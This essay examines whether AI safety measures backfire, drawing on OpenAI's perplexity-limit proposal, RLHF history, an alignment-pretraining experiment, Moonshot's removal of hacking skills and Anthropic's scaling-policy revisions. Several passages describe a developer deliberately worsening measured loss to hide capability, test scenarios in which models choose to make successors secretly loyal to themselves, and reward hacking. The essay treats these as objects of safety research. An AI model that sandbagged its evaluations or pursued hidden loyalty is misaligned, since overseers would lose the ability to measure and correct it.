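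Intelligence agencies have formalised self-criticism more than most organisations, after failures such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In one technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list several explanations and check which of them each piece of evidence counts against. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use this technique or not, on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The trained analysts skipped some of the steps. Evidence that the technique reduced the tendency to favour one's first idea was mixed, and the technique may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found it more useful to adjust analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, and to average several analysts' estimates.

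So a procedure can look rigorous and make people consider alternatives without bringing them closer to the truth. This doesn't show that red teams or premortems have the same flaw, since they work differently and nobody seems to have tested them on a comparable problem. But the long lists of objections they produce are not enough to show that they improve decisions.

### Paying strangers to find mistakes

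GiveWell, which recommends charities by estimating how much good they do per dollar, is a favourable case for open criticism. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, pointed out that GiveWell's estimate for deworming children assumed that the gains in their adult income never faded, although the data suggested a decline. GiveWell agreed that accounting for a decline might lower the estimate by 10 to 30 percent, and paid the institute for the criticism. It then held a contest called "Change Our Mind". The two first prizes, of $20,000 each, went to a critique of how GiveWell handles uncertainty and a critique of its figures for water treatment. GiveWell later began publishing ranges for important inputs as well as single numbers.

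GiveWell had already published its spreadsheets, so a stranger could find a mistake and calculate how much it mattered. Few plans in AI safety are set out in that much detail. A critic who thinks a research programme speeds up dangerous AI usually has no published estimate to correct.

Effective altruists held a much broader contest the same year, inviting criticism of anything in the movement. It attracted 341 entries, and the top prizes went to critiques of GiveWell's model and of a well-known method for forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. A few weeks later FTX collapsed. The movement's dependence on one donor was public knowledge, but no top prize went to a warning about it, though entrants could not have been expected to discover the fraud. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that summer that organisations often welcome sweeping criticism but resent specific complaints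 about what particular people did. It is hard to trace any major decision by the movement to the contest, whereas the collapse of FTX changed a great deal within months.

FTX's charitable foundation had offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its own probability estimates about AI by stated amounts. The design was clever because the judges had to announce their beliefs beforehand and could not praise an argument while quietly ignoring it. But the foundation closed before it could award the prizes.

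Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, held a more conventional contest in 2023. It divided $225,000 among six entries on when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. One of the two first prizes went to economists who argued that interest rates would be higher if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. The other went to an essay attacking the analogy between human evolution and a sudden failure of alignment. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for arguments against its own reasons for concern, but the judges said they did not endorse everything in the winning entries. Open Philanthropy also does not seem to have named any grant it changed as a result. No AI safety group seems to have published an outside attack on its whole strategy in 2025 or 2026.

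### A limit on how well models predict text

A November 2026 proposal from OpenAI shows what early open criticism can contribute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor what AI systems do. Eight days later, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued more generally for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

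The measure itself is simple. A model reads a text and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position i, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and its perplexity is e to the power L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026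 than in the previous years, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022.

Pachocki had already attacked the plan in the essay that proposed it. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki admits there that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't correspond to particular dangerous abilities, that nobody knows how low they can go, and that they miss progress made after pretraining. Outside critics agreed about the last weakness and found others within two weeks.

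One of these critics was Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for doing well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

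OpenAI's data support this objection over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, the agreement would have barely restricted most of the models OpenAI released before 2026. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so a limit would restrict more today. But Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

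Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A very capable model could write without ever using the letter Z, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice that, so a company would cheat more subtly. It might train its model to give 1 percent of the tokens in the test a probability 22,000 times too low. Since the natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, this adds 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, to the loss. OpenAI's entire published improvement since GPT-3.5 is only about 0.2, so the trick would hide roughly half of it. Auditors could inspect the training data, or retrain the model briefly to see whether the missing ability returns. They would have more trouble if the company had an innocent reason for using an unusual training method.

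The third objection is that the limit, which is meant to gain time for safety, could backfire by moving the whole industry towards a riskier way of making models more capable. If companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models aims that their developers did not intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the artificial tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

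How likely this is depends on what companies would do without the limit. They already have strong commercial reasons to expand reinforcement learning, so a limit on pretraining would do harm only through the *extra* effort it caused. Kaplan shows that the incentive exists but doesn't estimate its size. The worry also applies mainly to a limit on loss alone. Pachocki had also proposed "other measurements", without settling which, and Kaplan suggested tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. If a limit covered ability after training, companies would gain much less by switching to reinforcement learning.

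Larsen and colleagues describe another danger, which would remain even if nobody cheated. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, and could use them all at once when it ended. Suppose the limit lasts a year and companies then make up the lost progress in two months. Each new ability would still arrive later than it would have without the limit, but there would be only one-sixth as much time to study it. Someone might also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because the extra time is valuable and the companies might lift the limit gradually or not at all. They would prefer a version that also limited research on training methods.

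As an employee of OpenAI's closest competitor, Kaplan was one of the few critics who could compare the proposal with unpublished results from models of similar strength. Entrants in a public contest would not have had those results, though working for a competitor might also seem a reason to discount the criticism. The criticism came while the proposal was still easy to change, since no company had yet accepted a limit. But OpenAI is under no obligation to answer it, and no one has to decide whether Kaplan is right until someone is given the job of judging whether companies have kept to a limit. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki did not say who that would be.

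## Testing whether safety measures increase the danger

Kaplan predicted that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards riskier methods, but nobody can measure the effects of a limit that doesn't exist yet. For a few other safety measures that are already in use, there is some evidence about what would have happened without them.

| Measure | Expected effect | Measured effect | How people noticed | Backfire? |
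|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model on human ratings, 2019 | Text that people rate highly | Only text that people rate very low | Researchers looked after training ended | Shown |
| Developing human-feedback training | Progress on alignment | More useful chatbots, with only guesses about the effect on AI's pace | Argument after ChatGPT's success | Suspected |
| Writing about AI that misbehaves | Better-prepared people | A small model chose misbehaviour somewhat more often | Controlled training runs | Shown on a simple test, suspected elsewhere |
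| Removing cyberattack material | Less skill at hacking | Success on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent | The developer trained versions with and without it | No sign of one |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Early warning | Scores rose quickly, for unknown reasons | Repeated testing | Suspected |

### A reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early OpenAI project that trained language models on human judgments. People chose the best of several pieces of text, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the language model practised writing text that the second model scored highly. To keep the language model from drifting into nonsense that happened to score well, the researchers subtracted a penalty. The total reward was

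R = r − βD

where r is the predicted human rating, D measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets the size of the penalty.

A training run went wrong while the researchers slept because a code change had reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, since the model would also gain by writing as strangely as possible. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two errors cancelled for D, and the model in effect maximised −r − βD. It wrote fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent.

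The training backfired, because the model would have behaved better with no training at all. It did no lasting harm, since the researchers found the problem when the run ended. The raters judged fresh samples throughout the run but had no way to stop it. The researchers suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to halt the production line.

Ratings can also go up while something goes wrong. In the same project, a model that was supposed to summarise news articles learned to copy whole sentences from them 98 percent of the time. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84 percent of the time, perhaps because copied text is quick to check. Copying kept the summaries accurate, so this wasn't a backfire. But the copying couldn't be seen in the ratings, and the researchers had to compare the summaries with the articles to find it. Averages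 can also hide answers that get worse during preference training. *FlipGuard* (2024) proposes a constraint to prevent this.

### Whether human feedback sped up commercial AI

That project's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. If RLHF hastened dangerous AI more than it helped people control it, it backfired in the way Ngo calls indirect.

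Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, still thinks the work was worthwhile. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) argues that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study its failures or build better methods, such as having AI systems help people judge answers that are too hard to judge alone. He thinks RLHF added little to companies' profits at the time because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He also doubts that holding RLHF back would have gained much time, since people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up.

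A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success came from RLHF. These are separate claims, and there is little evidence for either.

The best evidence on how much RLHF mattered commercially comes from two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on good examples and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because the public could use it easily. Another commenter, who had tested the older model in conversation, found ChatGPT clearly better. But the two text-davinci models may also have differed in their original training data. The critic also pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot of early 2023, which seemed to have been built without RLHF and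 behaved too badly to be a viable product. Sydney would be good evidence that RLHF mattered commercially, but the account of its training was an outsider's guess.

The two sides moved closer together on the size of ChatGPT's effect. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent. Christiano found this plausible and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go towards the most general and powerful systems. If we multiply Christiano's highest figure by five and give RLHF half the credit, RLHF brought advanced AI ten weeks closer. If we use his lowest figure and give RLHF a tenth of the credit, it brought advanced AI less than a day closer.

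Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference to safety. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters. This is true, but it applies to the harm as well: if he brought RLHF forward by a year, researchers could study its failures a year earlier and companies could sell it a year earlier. So if somebody else would have developed it anyway, both the benefit and the harm of his work are smaller, but we still don't know which is larger.

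To know whether RLHF backfired, we would have to compare the lost time with what researchers learned. If each month of lost time raised the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, the research would have to lower that chance by about the same amount to make up for a loss of four weeks. Nobody has measured either quantity. Since 2023, reinforcement learning has become one of the main ways of making models more capable, which supports the critic's view that this line of work was commercially important. But much of it now rewards models for correct solutions rather than for pleasing raters, and companies had plenty of reasons to develop that without help from safety researchers. RLHF probably sped up commercial AI somewhat, but the claim that it did more harm than good is only a suspicion.

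### Stories about misbehaving AI

AI companies train models on internet text, which includes warnings about the dangers of AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the worry that these warnings could be self-fulfilling. A model might learn from them that powerful AI systems tend to deceive people, and then deceive people because it is a powerful AI system. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, made it more likely to cheat. One remedy would be to filter writing about "AI doom" out of the training data, though this might reduce the model's general ability.

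In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this worry. They trained four versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems misbehaved in one version's documents and behaved well in the other's.

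The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. Another 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents, to test whether any effect spread. The table shows how often each model chose to misbehave.

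| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of misbehaving AI made the model worse, but only on questions that resembled the stories. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, so a score of 51 percent is little evidence that the model is consistently misaligned. The effect of removing text is better evidence that existing writing about AI does harm, because that effect appeared on both sets of questions. But the filter removed about 9 percent of all documents, including general discussion of AI and fiction about evil machines such as HAL 9000, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from safety researchers' writing and how much from fiction.

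Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training, similar to what companies use to make a model helpful and safe. The model that had read about misbehaving AI now did better than the one that had read ordinary text, possibly because training can more easily correct bad behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. But when the researchers concentrated the stories about misbehaving AI near the end of pretraining, some of the damage lasted. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read them misbehaved 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

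The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could afford only one training run of each kind, so the results may not hold for a frontier model that acts on its own for hours. Still, they suggest that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones, and doing so lowered scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Removing the other discussion of AI as well made little further difference. A developer who added good examples would not need safety researchers to stop writing.

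Other experiments suggest that filtering has limits. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained models on artificial records of AI agents using software tools. They told the model that wrote these records to include harmful actions, then deleted those actions before training. The trained models still became misaligned. Something in the remaining steps, perhaps their wording or order, seems to have passed on the tendency, though the researchers could not say what. Every model trained this way, even on harmless records, also did worse on general tests of truthfulness and toxic language, so the training itself reduced safety in a way that filtering didn't prevent.

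Two other projects look for better options than deleting all training data that seems harmful. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict from a model's training data whether it will become misaligned. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes inserting short reflections on safety throughout the pretraining text, so that a model reads about dangerous things together with reasons to be careful.

### Removing hacking skills before a release

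Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made a similar comparison on a far more capable model. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. As that training went on, the model became steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training text and security tasks among its reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so it removed the security material and tasks but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

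Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. A model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 percent. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had succeeded on 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore took away only about one-sixth of the model's gain over K3.

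So the measure worked slightly, but it could still have backfired by making Moonshot more willing to publish. If Moonshot would have released the 90.5 percent version anyway, the removal reduced the danger a little. If it would otherwise have kept the weights private, the removal led it to release a model with an 81 percent success rate to everyone. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim is only to avoid releasing weights that would extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. Either effect is smaller because attackers already had a slightly better tool, a downloadable model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek that scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count.

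Users might also undo the removal. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, reports that people with access to a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Removing knowledge should be harder to reverse, since a user has to supply what is missing. But a model that succeeds on four tasks in five is not missing much, and a skilled attacker could provide more exercises. Moonshot could find out how much this matters by retraining the released model on the deleted material and repeating the test.

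### Whether tests become targets

Moonshot could see how little the removal had achieved because it had a test of hacking ability. Some people worry that such tests also give developers a target, as school exams do for teachers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives a suggestive example. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. A few months later, the best closed models began to solve some of its tasks, and Kimi K3 later did too. On another hacking test, ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

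Scores would rise if developers were training for the tests, but they would also rise if models were simply getting better at programming. Moonshot did include security tasks in its training, although Maier thinks nobody there was deliberately teaching the model to hack. One way to separate the explanations is to write two equally hard tests, publish one and keep the other secret. If scores rose faster on the published test, it would have become a target. Nobody seems to have done this for dangerous abilities, so the claim that tests become targets remains a suspicion. The Moonshot case, however, is a definite example of a developer learning from a test how well a precaution had worked.

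### The climb to Armageddon

All these measurements ask whether a measure did what it was supposed to do. In 2024 three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argued that a measure could do exactly that and still be harmful. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her to climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so you should refuse. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

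1. AI will certainly fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If we make AI safer, we should expect it to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make the world worse.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, is fine because it doesn't make them more dangerous later.

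If the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, failure is eventually certain, as it is for a movement that keeps reconsidering an irreversible step. But if the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails is only about 19 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk can keep falling, because every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices. They add that safety requires precise control, while a powerful system can do damage by acting at random. These are good reasons to expect trouble if AI becomes more powerful without limit, but they are weaker if people stop at some level of power and spend the following years making AI safe at that level.

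The argument can hold even if failure is not certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI fails early and does 10 units of harm. With it, AI either never fails or fails later and does 100 units. The measure is worthwhile only if it has more than a 90 percent chance of preventing failure. If the later failure would do 20 units of harm, anything above 50 percent is enough. So we also need to know how much worse a later failure would be.

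A later failure might be no worse if people meanwhile got better at limiting the damage, as a climber might fall further but land on a cushion. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures may make the time of failure less predictable, which is harmful if damage grows faster and faster over time. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before AI fails. A failure after exactly five years does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely after three years or seven, the average damage is (9 + 49) / 2 = 29 units.

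Delaying a failure also adds less harm if an early failure would already be fatal. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 analysis of opinions about AI risk, describes the view that people can't learn alignment by trial and error because the first failure may kill everyone. Anyone who holds this view should welcome any delay, since it gives people more years to live and more time for research. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument has less force once a failure would be fatal, though they think AI could do worse things than kill us. Their argument should therefore most worry people who expect humanity to survive early failures.

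The premise that safety measures make AI more powerful at its first failure is also true of only some measures. It fits those that make AI reliable enough to sell, as critics say RLHF did, and those that attract investment by making AI look safe. A pause or a limit on abilities would keep AI less powerful when it first fails.

The strongest reply to the argument is that we should compare everything that happens, not just the first failures. Cappelen and colleagues discuss an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times worse, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but say that in reality an early disaster might prompt people to prevent the later ones.

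This answer is somewhat persuasive. Suppose a safety measure would prevent an accident that kills 10,000 people, and that a later accident could kill a billion. Letting the early accident happen would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of the later one by more than 1 in 100,000. A shocking disaster could easily reduce it that much. But it could also make governments more secretive or set off a race to rebuild, and the safety measure might reduce the chance of the later accident by far more than 1 in 100,000. The calculation depends almost entirely on how the measure changes the chance of the later accident, which the four premises don't establish.

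The principle that we should avoid what makes the world worse can also do harm. Following it here would mean allowing thousands of preventable deaths because of a guess about how the survivors would react. Somebody who reaches that conclusion has probably made a mistake in their reasoning, which is Yudkowsky's reason for injunctions.

It is still useful to ask whether a particular safety measure prevents serious failures or only the small ones that would have given warning. Some people have objected to RLHF on these grounds, because it teaches models to avoid whatever looks bad to a rater and may leave deeper faults in place. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the deeper faults and study them. This is a good answer if developers do that research, but they can sell a well-behaved chatbot without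 doing it.

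## Writing down in advance how a plan could backfire

Christiano and his critic were still arguing in 2023 about whether RLHF had backfired, partly because nobody had written down in 2017 what would count as a backfire. Each could therefore choose the evidence afterwards. Pre-registration makes this harder because people record their predictions and tests before they know the results. A premortem can list many ways a plan might do harm, but planners can still decide later that none of them happened.

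Suppose a group is about to run alarming adverts in support of a law on AI testing, and a critic warns that the adverts could put off undecided legislators. The organisers can dismiss a fall in support as a temporary dip, and their opponents can call the campaign a disaster even if support stays flat. Both claims would be harder to make if the group had first published an entry like this one.

| Part of the entry | Example | What people could do without it |
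|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The adverts make undecided legislators think the group exaggerates | Blame a bad result on something else |
| Observable sign | Less support for the law in private interviews with these legislators | Pick whichever measure looks best |
| Threshold | A fall of five percentage points | Call any fall small |
| Date | Within six months of the first advert | Keep waiting for support to recover |
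| Judge | A pollster whose fee doesn't depend on the result | Mark their own work |
| Action | Stop the adverts and publish the result | Admit the backfire and carry on |

### How much the sign should change one's mind

Suppose the group thinks the campaign has a 20 percent chance of backfiring. It expects to see the fall in 60 percent of backfires, and in 10 percent of other cases because of unrelated news or bad luck. If the fall happens, the probability that the campaign has backfired is

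(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

Out of 1,000 such campaigns, 200 would backfire, and 120 of those would show the fall. Of the 800 that would not backfire, 80 would also show it. That leaves 800 campaigns with no fall, 80 of which would still backfire, so not seeing the fall lowers the probability of backfiring from 20 percent to 10 percent.

If a backfire does twice as much harm as a success does good, the campaign's expected value at the start is 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, so it is worth running. After the chance of success falls from 80% to 40%, the expected value is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, so the group should stop.

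If the organisers would explain away half of all falls, the probability of a backfire when they report no fall is about 16 percent instead of 10. If they would explain away every fall, it stays at 20 percent, and outsiders learn nothing from the interviews. Opponents can distort the result in the other direction. If they can choose afterwards among five unrelated signs, each with a 10 percent chance of appearing by chance, they will find at least one in 41 percent of the campaigns that did no harm.

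The 10 percent figure for accidental falls also needs checking. If there are only 40 undecided legislators, a fall of five points means two people changed their minds, which could easily happen by chance. If accidental falls happened 30 percent of the time, seeing one would raise the probability of a backfire only to 33 percent. The entry also covers only one mechanism, so if the adverts persuaded an investor to found another AI company, interviews with legislators would not reveal it.

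### Evidence from medicine and psychology

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with a placebo. Its organisers had planned a formal test only for benefit, but the board monitoring the trial added a limit for harm before it saw results by treatment group. In 1989 two of the drugs crossed that limit and the organisers stopped giving them. Of the 755 patients on those drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so they would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heart rhythm.

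Most research on pre-registration is about exaggerated benefits rather than unnoticed harm. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (R. Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later. Researchers had registered all the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in advance on a public website where they must declare their main outcome.

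Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success in almost half of these trials, close to the earlier 57 percent.

But registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around then could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin thought tougher comparisons were an unlikely explanation, because the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones. They also thought industry funding was unlikely to explain it, because companies helped to fund nearly all the later trials, which should have made positive results more common. However, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and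 Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. The 8 percent success rate is also low for large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28 percent) favoured the treatment on the main outcome, so something particular to this institute's trials probably contributed.

Psychology has a similar gap. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before the researchers have any results. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Part of the difference could be because more than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps ones that somebody doubted. But even among the registered reports that tested something new, only about 50 percent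 supported the first hypothesis.

Registration does little if nobody compares the result with the plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported exactly the outcomes specified in advance. The others left out a total of 354 specified outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, even though the trials had editors, reviewers and public registrations. A campaign group has none of these unless it arranges them, so the entry needs a judge.

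### Mapping the routes to harm

Public health planners often draw a logic model, a diagram of how a programme's activities should lead to its results. In 2015 Chris Bonell and colleagues proposed that planners also draw a "dark logic model" of how the programme could do harm. They applied the idea in retrospect to a British youth programme meant, among other things, to reduce teenage pregnancy. In its evaluation, 16 percent of the young women who took part reported a pregnancy, compared with 6 percent of similar young women elsewhere. The evaluators had not assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. But the programme also brought vulnerable teenagers together, and they may have influenced one another. If planners had identified that risk beforehand, they could have measured friendships as well as pregnancies.

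*Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* gives the example of a British school improvement programme that was followed by worse progress in reading, and calls results like this "paradoxical".

In *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, researchers drew a dark logic model before a trial that trained local people as alcohol health champions. They began with a grid of possible harms in five categories, then examined each harm in one of three ways that Bonell and colleagues recommend: thinking about how people and institutions might interact unexpectedly, looking at similar programmes, or asking people who knew the area. The group with the adverts could do the same by working out how AI companies would respond, reading about climate campaigns and asking legislators' staff.

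*Hospital at home (virtual wards)* describes how researchers drew a dark logic model of hospital care at home and used it to find risks that nobody had studied. This is a modest benefit, and nobody seems to have tested whether programmes with dark logic models do less harm than programmes without them.

The planners still have to guess how likely each harm is, and research on forecasting suggests that individual experts are unreliable. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to predict how hard online workers would work at pressing keys under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual ones. A sizeable share of the academics wrongly predicted that a tiny payment would backfire, making people work less hard than no payment at all. Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 programmes to get about 61,000 gym members to exercise more,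 and found that outside forecasters could not predict which would work best.

A group should therefore average several people's estimates and not rely much on its starting figure of 20 percent. Stopping the campaign makes sense only above a probability of one in three. After seeing the fall, someone who had started at 5 percent would be at 24 percent and want to continue, while someone who had started at 40 percent would be at 80 percent and want to stop. They could agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about stopping, unless they had also agreed beforehand when to stop.

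### Anthropic's if-then commitments

The closest equivalent in AI is an if-then commitment, a developer's promise to take certain precautions if its models reach a certain level of ability. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and to define the tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below. An earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place.

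Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of revisions. The table lists the revisions most relevant to whether the company can reinterpret its commitments.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A general argument that a model is far from a threshold replaces fixed tests | Fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | It added unnecessary complexity |
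| May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | They add little to the risks it addresses |
| February 2026 | No more promise to hold back regardless of what rivals do | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers setting the pace |
| April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to progress in AI's abilities, not to researchers' productivity | The old wording was ambiguous |
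| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress cannot meet the threshold for automated research, even if AI is speeding it up a lot | The threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first applied that security standard to a model. Two weeks before the February 2026 change, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had passed the threshold for automated research was getting harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

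That threshold has since become the most important one. It is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI's abilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not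 been crossed.

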